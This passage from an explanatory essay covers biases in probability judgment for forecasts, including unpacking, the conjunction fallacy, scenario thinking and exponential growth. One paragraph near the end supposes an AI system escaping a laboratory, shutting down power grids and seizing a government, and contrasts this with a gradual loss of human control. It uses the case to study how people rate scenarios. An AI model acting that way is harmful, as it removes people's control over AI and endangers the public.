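| Group and missing branches | Catch-all in the full tree | If people ignored the missing causes | If they allowed for them fully | What they answered |
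|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 16.7% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The column for ignoring the missing causes is calculated from the published averages by removing the missing branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to 100%. The first group of students did barely better than that, answering almost as if starters and ignition systems could not fail.

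The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the mechanics made about 40% of the adjustment they should have made, compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the comparison is rough, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than novices, though they also failed to adjust completely.

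The students' error is partly excusable, because they may reasonably have assumed that a diagram of causes included the main ones, even with a warning that it was incomplete. Some may also have put faults from a missing branch under a remaining one, for instance by blaming the battery for a bad starter. And because the 46.8% figure comes from other students' guesses rather than repair records, it is a standard of consistency, not accuracy. The mechanics who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 41% of failures, while the students blamed it for 26%.

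These answers also concern only how people divide up failures that have already happened, while forecasters usually want to know how likely a failure is. In a follow-up study, Slovic and colleagues found a result more worrying for forecasting: people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failure from all causes less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

### Support theory

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

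P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support, the strength of the evidence for a description as it appears to the person judging.

Unpacking means breaking a general outcome into named specific cases. The theory's rule is that if A1, A2 and so on are separate cases that together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2 or ... or An)

Naming the cases can therefore increase the support for A but never reduce it. In the simplest version, the total support is the sum of the support for each named case.

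Suppose someone is judging whether, by 2045, a single other type of battery will have replaced lithium-ion in most new electric cars. In this invented example, they feel 20 units of support for this happening and 80 for it not happening, so they judge its probability to be 20/100, or 20%. If a colleague instead asks about "sodium-ion, lithium-sulfur or some other type", these get 14, 8 and 18 units, for a total of 40. With the opposing 80 units unchanged, the judged probability rises to 40/120, or 33%.

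A sceptical colleague could instead unpack the alternative into two possibilities, that lithium-ion still powers most new electric cars or that no single type of battery does. If these get 110 and 50 units, the support for the alternative doubles to 160, and the probability of a successor falls to 20/180, or 11%. If both colleagues unpack their sides, the probability returns to 20% (40/200), though nobody has learned anything new about batteries at any stage.

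Unpacking might have this effect because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked, or because it draws their attention to cases they already knew about. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, looked for the effect in doctors. They told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen and asked them to judge the probability of various diagnoses. One group's list contained gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

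The doctors with the short list gave the catch-all a 50% probability, while those with the long list gave the same set of possibilities a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. The doctors are very unlikely to have forgotten appendicitis, the textbook cause of pain in that spot, so attention probably played a part as well as memory.

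The wording also affected what medical students said they would do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 of them the case of a woman with a fever, a headache and a long history of lupus. Both versions of the case mentioned that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis as an example, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, such as a bleed inside the skull, 32% did.

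### How a question divides up the possibilities

A question can also suggest a set of possibilities without naming each of them. People who know nothing about a contest with ten candidates will often give each a one-in-ten chance. This equal share, called an ignorance prior, depends on how many possibilities a person thinks there are. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed that wording alone can change how many possibilities people consider, and therefore their estimates, an effect called partition dependence. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and draws estimates towards 50%. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, and draws estimates towards 14%.

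The original samples were small, with only 94 participants in the first study. In that study, 49% of answers to the "which one" questions matched the equal share, compared with 19% of answers to the yes-or-no questions. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. Their paper was a registered report, which means reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data.

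| Event | Median, yes-or-no wording | Median, "which one" wording | Equal share under "which one" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a lacrosse league of seven | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's shares rise most of 30 leading stocks | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The hottest day next week is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| One of 100 applicants gets one of ten jobs | 70% | 50% | 10% |

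Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the "which one" wording should raise the estimate for the weekday question. It did, which rules out the idea that such wording simply makes people more cautious. The effects were clear for the weekday and the job applicant, and smaller for Sunday. The evidence for the lacrosse question was mixed, since only one of two statistical tests showed a difference, and there was no reliable effect for IBM. The effects were generally weaker than the original ones.

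Another study offered people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular company's shares rose most that day. In 2003, 23% took the bet when its wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% did when it suggested thirty. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction that was consistent with chance. Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to their choices and Ding and Feldman did not, which may have affected the results. Ding and Feldman consider the replication mostly successful, which seems fair for probability estimates, but there is now less reason to think that the effect extends to people's choices.

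The effect could still distort a survey about technology. Suppose respondents estimate the probability that each option on a form will heat most homes in 2060, and the form lists four named technologies and "something else". A respondent who knows little about heating might start near 20% for each. If the form listed nine named technologies, they might start near 10% for each, including "something else". The starting estimate for "something else" would halve partly because the form was longer, whether or not the five extra technologies were serious contenders.

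### When naming cases lowers the estimate

In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) tested an exception to the unpacking rule with 162 students in Britain and the United States. One question described Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three describe the same possibility, because the last two still include every other pet.

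Across seven such questions, the average was 56.2% when the question named no case and 57.3% when it named a typical one, like tarantulas, but it fell to 44.6% when the question named an atypical one, like horses. Support theory rules out such a drop, since naming a case should never reduce support. The researchers suggest that people normally think of a category's typical members, so an atypical example makes them judge a weaker case than they would otherwise have had in mind.

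Other students spent a minute memorising a list that included either the typical or the untypical cases, then answered the general question. Their averages were 55.1% and 55.0%, almost the same as without a list. Having an untypical case such as horses fresh in memory was not enough to lower the estimate, which fell only when the case was part of the question. This is a problem for any theory in which an estimate depends only on what comes to mind.

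Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2004 in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. People in their research judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "a disease". But mentioning an untypical case can raise the judged likelihood if people find that case more convincing than whatever it displaces.

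The variety of examples in a question can also affect how likely people think an outcome is. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report four experiments with 1,115 people. One question, for example, was how likely an Italian businessman was to visit a European city in the next month. Overall, people gave higher estimates when the question mentioned varied examples (Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki) than when it mentioned similar ones (Warsaw, Budapest, Prague), even though both versions ended with "or some other European city". In a small pilot experiment, the average estimate with no examples fell between the two. Perhaps three similar cities keep people's attention on one part of Europe. Listing three slightly different lithium batteries in a question about energy storage might narrow attention in the same way.

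Detail can also lower an estimate by making an event feel more complicated. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people already had the details readily in mind. The extra detail then reminded them of nothing new and only complicated the description, which they apparently took as a sign that the event was unlikely. This partly supports the idea that a feeling of difficulty lowers judged probability. However, the difficulty came from a more complicated description, and people may respond differently when they struggle to imagine how something could happen.

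### Does unpacking improve an estimate?

Most of these experiments show that a description changed people's answers, but not which answer was better. Medicine is a rare exception, because answers can be checked against published studies of what happened to similar patients. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years.

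Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should total 100%, but the physicians' average estimates totaled 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Each physician compared one specific outcome with an unspecified set of alternatives, and gave too much weight to the specific one. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to treat the choice of outcome as a hint that it was likely.

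The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Of 149 medical students who read about the same man, about half judged the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital, and the rest judged the chance that he would die there. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%. But Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, identified conditions in which people's estimates for a complete set of possibilities add up to less than 100%.

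Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, instead of setting one named diagnosis against everything else. The same advice seems sensible for technology forecasts. If one panel estimates the chance that fusion will be the largest source of electricity in 2080, and three others do the same for solar power, nuclear fission and everything else, each panel may overrate its own candidate. Showing every panel all four estimates would at least reveal a total above 100%, such as 164%, though not which estimates were too high.

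A longer list can correct an estimate that was too low because people overlooked real routes, but it can also inflate one that was about right. A workshop might list all forty ways to store summer electricity and raise everyone's estimate to 33%. If every method needs the same hard-to-find catalyst, the true chance is still 9.9%. Listing another forty methods that need it could raise the estimate further, though the true chance would be only 10%.

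## Can a detailed story make a future seem too likely?

People can also overestimate how likely a future is when they hear one route to it described in convincing detail. Each detail may make the story easier to picture, but it is one more thing that has to come true.

The conjunction rule is the exact form of this limit. The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability that one of them happens:

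P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens, so the rule holds for any two events, whether or not one causes the other.

In an invented story, hydrogen airliners come to fly most short routes by 2050 because an engine maker builds a reliable hydrogen engine, regulators approve it, hydrogen becomes cheap, airports install storage tanks, and airlines replace their fleets. If each step has an 80% chance once the steps before it have happened, the chance that the story is still on track falls from 80% after the first step to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%. The story will probably not come true, even though no single step looks doubtful.

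The 33% applies only to this route. If hydrogen airliners could also arrive another way, such as by airlines converting their old aircraft instead of buying new ones, the overall chance that they arrive is higher.

### Poland, floods and oil

People who judge a story by how well its events fit together may rate the whole story as more likely than its ending alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. Everyone chose from nine answers, from less than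 0.01% to 50% or more.

The second group's event was the first group's plus an invasion. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with the first group's 0.14% for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers.) The same forecasters also answered a question about oil, and that April, 245 Canadian students had answered one about a flood.

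| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended (forecasters) | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

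The forecasters judged all the events very unlikely, and 0.14% and 0.47% are only about one step apart on the answer scale, where 0.5% came directly after 0.1%. Still, a threefold difference in the wrong direction is striking among professional forecasters.

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who pictures Americans using 30% less oil will think of a price rise anyway. They had seen a similar effect in a study about crime, in which 171 students read about Mr. P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the possibility included a motive, stopping the employee from talking to the police. An added cause tended to raise estimates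 if it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely in itself and was not the first thing people would think of.

### Comparing a story with its ending

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions of a question, so the contradiction is between the two groups' answers rather than within any one person's. Tversky and Kahneman call this a conjunction error. They reserve the term "conjunction fallacy" for cases where people compare the two events directly and still rank them in the wrong order.

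Many people judge a detailed outcome to be more likely than a broader one that includes it, even when they are predicting the future. In October 1980, 93 people in Oregon imagined that the tennis player Björn Borg had reached the next Wimbledon final, and ranked four possible outcomes by likelihood. 72% thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title that summer, so a story in which he won seemed more typical of him. The respondents probably did not take "lose the first set" to mean that he also lost the match. When 56 other people checked lists of set results against this statement, almost all accepted matches that Borg went on to win.

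The best-known example concerns Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone correctly ranked bank teller as more likely. People evidently understood the rule well enough to follow it when they weren't given the detailed description.

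### Is it really an error?

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that no answer about Linda's job or about diplomacy in 1983 can break the rules of probability as most statisticians understand it. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases, so for them a single event has no probability. Gigerenzer quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who thought that probability theory had nothing to do with whether Germany would one day be at war with Liberia.

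This defence would also make much of forecasting meaningless, because forecasters often give probabilities to events that can happen only once. Gigerenzer accepts that the answers violate Bayesian theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and is more natural for such forecasts.

The defence doesn't apply to dice either, since anyone can roll them repeatedly. In another of the 1983 experiments, students bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. They would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Even so, 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, presumably because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

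Bets on politics show a similar pattern. In *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* (2026), participants put a value on lotteries on the 2024 US presidential election, on the state of the economy, and on combinations of the two. They valued the combinations more than the single outcomes, especially when a combination suited their party, as a Harris victory with a stronger economy did for Democrats. It is unclear whether Democrats found that combination more believable or just more pleasant to bet on.

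Gigerenzer had a better argument, that the fallacy depends on how the question is worded. In two experiments by the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, 91% and 83% of people committed it when they ranked the probabilities of statements about Linda. Only 22% and 17% did when Fiedler instead asked how many of a group of people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar drop. They asked people how many men had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. When the question asked for percentages, 65% committed the fallacy, but only 25% did when it asked about 100 men. The rate fell to 11% when people also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

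In all these studies, each person answered both questions. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) gave each of 1,032 Americans only one question about Linda and one about James, a college dropout from a family of artists. The questions asked about numbers of people. The study was a preregistered replication of joint 2001 work by Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig. Hertwig had suggested that people might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, so some participants saw the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists".

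| Average answer: how many of 100 people like this are... | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Feminists (Linda) or artists (James) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Bank tellers (Linda) or Republicans (James) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the added trait almost doubled the estimate, and the clearer wording made no difference. Asking about numbers of people therefore doesn't remove the effect when each person sees only one question. It probably helps mainly by letting people notice that one group contains the other, which they can't do if they see only one group. Someone reading a single scenario about the future can't make that comparison either. There is also no obvious way to ask how many of 100 years like 1983 would include a diplomatic break.

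The effect did not appear for James. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that his description matched an artist less well than Linda's matched a feminist, and the first row of the table supports this. They looked for this explanation only after seeing the result, but it agrees with earlier findings that the effect is most common when a very unlikely detail is paired with a very likely one. Extra detail apparently makes a story seem more likely only when it makes the story more convincing.

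### Did the invasion tell the forecasters something?

The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland may have given a higher probability because the story showed them one way relations could break down. Few people in the other group may have thought about how that could happen, so they gave a very low probability. If so, the detailed story corrected an underestimate, just as unpacking can.

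This reading of the Istanbul study is possible only because the two groups saw different questions. It also fits the finding that an added cause has more effect when it is not obvious. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people may be overestimating the detailed event, underestimating the general one, or both. If 0.47% was right for an invasion and a break, the other group should have given at least 0.47% for a break. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is weak evidence about which estimate was better, since both groups thought a break extremely unlikely.

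The forecasters must have known about the trouble in Poland, where the government had imposed martial law only seven months earlier. But they may not have connected it to the question, much as the doctors at Stanford surely knew about appendicitis but may not have considered it.

Or the forecasters may have answered an easier question by judging how likely a break would be if Russia did invade. Tversky and Kahneman thought people often start from this probability and don't adjust it far enough. But the forecasters can't simply have given it as their answer, because hardly anyone would have thought the risk of a break after an invasion was only 0.47%.

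Learning about a new route can't explain the other results. Everyone who ranked Borg's chances saw all four outcomes, so nobody had information that the others lacked. In the 2021 replication, the word "feminists" did not suggest any new way for someone like Linda to end up working in a bank. Detail can evidently raise an estimate without giving people useful information. Researchers could test whether this also happened in Istanbul by repeating the study but first showing both groups the same list of ways relations might collapse.

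### When experts work through many stories

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years, and asked some of them to consider many detailed scenarios. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise from around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, about whether Canada would break up. The experts' probabilities for the basic question added up to 100%, as they should. When the experts judged narrower scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, their probabilities added up to 158% on average.

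This total means that at least some of the probabilities must be too high, whereas the Istanbul result didn't show the direction of the error. The physicians in Tel Aviv had a similar total, but each judged only one outcome. Tetlock's experts judged the whole set and could have added up the numbers themselves.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but they did worst in this exercise, with an average total of 209%. According to Econlib (2006), the foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. Their knowledge may have helped them fill in each story. Econlib quotes Tetlock's own explanation that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", so it becomes tiring to keep all the other possibilities in mind. Overcoming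 Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories, and that their accuracy did not change.

Scaling the probabilities back to 100% at the end, the usual remedy, does not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada will break up and an 80% chance that it won't. After the exercise, the scenarios in which it breaks up total 60%, and those in which it doesn't total 98%. Dividing everything by 1.58 gives a 38% chance of a break-up, almost twice the original estimate. The unlikely outcome gained more because it started further from 100%. Collins reports that after such adjustments the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

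Some of that lost accuracy may have been bad luck. Canada did not break up, but Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who had raised their estimate of the odds of a break-up was not obviously foolish. Econlib mentions a second exercise, about the Japanese economy, in which people again gave more weight to things that did not happen. Two cases are too few to show how much such exercises usually reduce accuracy. The impossible totals are firmer evidence, because they would be wrong whatever had happened in Canada.

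### How the two errors fit together

To work out the probability of an outcome, a forecaster has to multiply the chances of the steps along each route, then combine the chances of all the routes. People who judge by how smoothly the best story they can think of runs skip both calculations. They therefore overestimate the probability of a long, smooth story and underestimate the probability of an outcome that has many routes, each unlikely on its own.

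The hydrogen airliners have about a 33% chance of happening, and there is about the same chance that at least one of the forty ways to store summer electricity will work. Someone who judges the airliner story by its weakest link might put it near 80%. Each storage method looks nearly hopeless, and even the best would feel like a 1% chance. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman repeated their earlier warning that scenarios favour outcomes like the airliners. An outcome for which nobody has a story would seem less likely still.

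The same person can therefore make both errors, and the forecasters in the Istanbul study may have done so. They may have rated a diplomatic break too low because, with no stated cause, they had nothing to picture. Adding an invasion turned the break into a story, which they may have rated too high.

This account is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The researchers in Istanbul did not measure how easily anyone could imagine a break. They also explained many of their other results by representativeness, or how well an event matches a person's idea of someone or something. People can feel that Linda sounds like a feminist without simulating a sequence of events. There is also better evidence that a good story raises an estimate than that the lack of one lowers it.

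If the account is right, people will judge a sudden AI disaster to be more likely than a gradual one even when the two are equally likely, as long as each step of the sudden one seems to follow naturally from the one before. In the sudden disaster, an AI system might copy itself out of a laboratory, shut down power grids and seize control of a government within a week. In the gradual one, companies, courts and armies might hand over more and more decisions to AI for thirty years, each for its own reasons, until people can no longer take them back. The account also predicts that people who can't believe one step of the sudden disaster, such as the escape from the laboratory, will dismiss the whole story. Naming several ways the gradual disaster could happen should make people judge it more likely.

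None of the experiments described here tested these predictions, which are about what people will believe, not which disaster is more likely. Researchers could test the main prediction by copying the Istanbul study. One group would estimate the chance that people lose control of AI by 2060, and another the chance that an AI system escapes from a laboratory and people lose control of AI by 2060. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, so a higher estimate from the second group would show the effect without anyone having to know the true probability of either.

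## Why are distant technologies hard to imagine?

If people judge a future by how easily they can imagine a route to it, they will dismiss distant technologies that are unusually hard to imagine. Psychologists and foresight practitioners offer several reasons why distant technologies might be hard to imagine. People build imagined events out of memories, which offer little material for a distant future. Distance supposedly makes thinking vaguer. People also misjudge growth that compounds, and slow change gives them no dramatic moment to build a story around. The evidence for these explanations is very uneven, and recent evidence has weakened the one about distance.

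### Building the future from memories

In *Imagining novel futures*, the psychologist Rachel Anderson (2012) asked people to imagine one of three future events that differed in plausibility and in how much experience participants had of anything similar. Participants also wrote down related memories, noted which ones they had used, and recorded whether each came from their own life, someone else's or the media. Andonovski (2022) reports in *Episodic representation* that people linked about 90% of the details in their imagined events to a memory.

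The figure doesn't show that people need a precedent to imagine something. Anderson had asked participants for related memories, and people can find a memory related to almost any detail, such as a kitchen table, if they look for one. Even if every detail did come from memory, the combination could still be new. Anderson also found that people had no more trouble imagining the unfamiliar or implausible events than the others, and used memories just as much, but the memories came from different sources. People who have never done something presumably borrow from friends, news reports and films.

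The implausible events in the first Liège experiment were harder to imagine, perhaps because participants chose events that clashed with their lives, whereas Anderson supplied the events in her study.

For a technology without precedent, borrowed memories, such as scenes from films, may affect what people picture more than whether they can picture anything. Someone asked to imagine a household robot in 2060 might easily picture a metal butler from a film, but that image may be quite inaccurate. Similarly, the flood-plain managers Kates studied could imagine floods, but they got the size wrong.

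Imagined futures tend to be less detailed than memories. In *The role of the pre-commissural fornix in episodic autobiographical memory and simulation*, 27 people described past and future events in response to ten cue words. They gave an average of 121 specific details about the past events but only 59 about the future ones, for which they made more general remarks. People who recalled more specific details also imagined more (a correlation of 0.69), which fits the idea that people draw on memory to imagine the future. However, the correlation for general remarks was similar (0.73), so some of the pattern may reflect how much each person talks.

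Studies of patients with memory disorders provide better evidence. Andonovski cites research in which people with amnesia had difficulty imagining new events. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* describes patients with semantic dementia, who gradually lose their general knowledge of what things are and how the world works. They have great difficulty imagining their own futures, although their memories of recent events are relatively intact. Imagining evidently takes general knowledge as well as remembered scenes. People often lack that knowledge about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Someone may remember every power station they have visited without knowing what a fusion plant would need from the grid.

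### Does distance make thinking abstract?

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think about things more abstractly the further away they seem in time, in space, in social terms or in likelihood. A year before a friend's wedding, people think of it as a celebration of love, but by the day before they are thinking about what to wear. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) use the theory to explain why people fail to foresee the wider risks of new technologies. They argue that such risks are distant in all four ways, so people think about them too abstractly to see how one failure would lead to another.

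In a key 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope gave 32 people a list of 19 everyday activities and asked them to choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Half imagined doing the activities tomorrow and half imagined doing them next year. Those thinking about next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, such as "securing the house", by almost one standard deviation.

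*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the experiment in 78 laboratories, along with a similar one about distance in space and two new ones about likelihood and social distance. Each experiment had more than 2,900 participants. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people thought more abstractly about the distant version.

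| Distance | Near version | Far version | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A home just outside the participant's city | A home near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | A friend's move is 95% likely | The move is 5% likely | (new test) | 0.03 |
| Social | Someone similar does the activities | Someone dissimilar does them | (new test) | −0.27 |

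Only the effects of time and social distance were distinguishable from zero, and the social effect was the opposite of what was predicted. It disappeared once Calderon and colleagues accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding more flattering, which matters when people describe someone like themselves. People thinking about tomorrow chose the abstract description for an average of 9.09 of the 19 activities, compared with 9.41 for people thinking about next year. Five activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, but another five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction.

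SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a psychology conference in Budapest, reported that 19 of 20 published studies of the theory failed to replicate when repeated with larger samples.

The theory's defenders can still object that Calderon and colleagues relied on a single questionnaire, which covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction, although scores on it change strongly when researchers simply tell people to think abstractly. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, used a reaction-time task and did find that people associate the future with abstract concepts. However, they found little sign of the same association for the past, even though the past is also distant.

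The time spans studied are a bigger limitation here. As *Climate Change From a Distance* points out, most experiments on distance in time have covered less than a year. Forty years might produce the effect that one year did not, but the 1998 result, which seemed to show that a year was enough, doesn't justify assuming so.

Another, simpler explanation is that people know less about the settings of distant events. *Imagining the near and far future* (2011) reports three experiments on why people imagine near events more vividly than far ones, and attributes the difference to how well they know the place where they set the event. This explanation fits technology better. Locking a door next year is as easy to picture as locking it tomorrow, because it is probably the same door, but locking a door in 2060 is harder to picture because doors may work differently by then. People usually know less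 about events further in the future, and that may be the only reason those events are harder to imagine. If so, an outsider should find a new industrial process due next spring just as hard to picture as one due in 2060.

### Growth that compounds

A distant technology may also depend on quantities that grow exponentially, which people tend to badly underestimate. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponential series, in which each number is a fixed multiple of the one before, and asked them to continue these by intuition. One series was a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. If it keeps multiplying by about 2.7, it reaches roughly 22,000 five years later. People's guesses in such tasks were far too low, and it was not unusual for two thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. They made the same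 error with graphs. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth processes helped, and Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that showing people more points in the series didn't either.

The error reappeared in March 2020, when Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast asked Americans about the spread of the coronavirus. People tended to think of the growth as linear, with cases rising by the same number each day. Instructions on avoiding this mistake led them to see the growth as faster and to support social distancing more. In another experiment that year, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when told how long cases took to double than when told the daily growth rate.

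People can still make large errors over several years when growth is given as a doubling time. Suppose a country has 1,000 household robots, and the number doubles every nine months for six years. That is eight doublings, which multiply the number by 256, so the country ends up with 256,000 robots. Someone who sees 1,000 robots added in the first nine months, and expects the same increase every nine months after that, will predict 9,000.

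| Time passed | Robots, doubling every nine months | Robots, adding 1,000 every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 months | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 years | 16,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 years 3 months | 128,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 years | 256,000 | 9,000 |

Half of the robots arrive in the last nine months. After three years, halfway through the period, the country has only about 6% of the final number, so a person looking around then will see little sign of what is coming. Even someone who knows that the growth is exponential will predict only 64,000, a quarter of the true figure, if they think the number doubles once a year.

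These experiments show that people extrapolate badly, but not that a real trend will continue. If the robots' doubling time stretched to 18 months after three years, there would also be 64,000 at the end, and the person with the wrong doubling time would be right by luck. Low guesses about technology could sometimes reflect a sensible suspicion that growth will slow. That doesn't excuse the low guesses in the 1975 experiments, because the participants were asked to continue the series.

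Misjudging growth is also different from struggling to imagine. A person can easily picture a street full of robots. But if they assume a country with 9,000 robots, they won't think of the repair shops, insurance disputes or union campaigns that 256,000 might bring. In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, they are running their mental model from the wrong starting conditions.

### Change without a turning point

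Change can also be too slow to make a story. Kahneman and Tversky predicted that people would underestimate outcomes that arrive gradually, because they build scenarios around turning points, but the evidence for this is indirect. Andonovski argues that people typically represent events as having fairly definite beginnings and ends, which many technological changes lack. Suppose heat pumps warm 4% of a country's homes and gain two percentage points a year. After 25 years they warm 54%, but no single year provides a turning point for a scenario.

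Foresight practitioners often complain of what sounds like the opposite error. *The Means to Reach Further* (La Fontaine, 2014) quotes a manual by Andy Hines and Peter Bishop that describes people's mental models as "usually biased toward the past". According to Hines and Bishop, organisations uncritically believe that change will be incremental and will leave the present way of doing things more or less intact. It is odd that people should underestimate incremental change if they already expect it.

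Both claims could be true if people expect each year to resemble the last but don't add up the yearly changes. The managers of a boiler company might accept that heat pumps will gain two percentage points next year, and again the year after, yet still plan for a country where nearly everyone burns gas. This explanation is only a guess, and the practitioners' complaint comes from working with clients, not from experiments. Researchers could easily test the explanation by asking one group to estimate the yearly gain and another to estimate the share after 25 years, then checking whether the answers agree.

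### Why some climate futures lead to action

Climate change combines long horizons, unfamiliar conditions and slow accumulation, and institutions have more detailed models of it than of most technologies. Yet they often do little with them. Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, ask why banks, regulators and governments act on some modelled futures while others stay inert. Their answer is a framework with four conditions:

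- **Constructive simulation:** decision-makers can turn the future into events that they can picture and examine.
- **Narrative scaffolding:** the events have an order, with causes, thresholds and knock-on effects.
- **Social stabilisation:** colleagues have discussed and rehearsed the future often enough to share a picture of it, even if they still disagree about it.
- **Cultural legitimation:** the future makes sense within the institution's values, duties and local knowledge.

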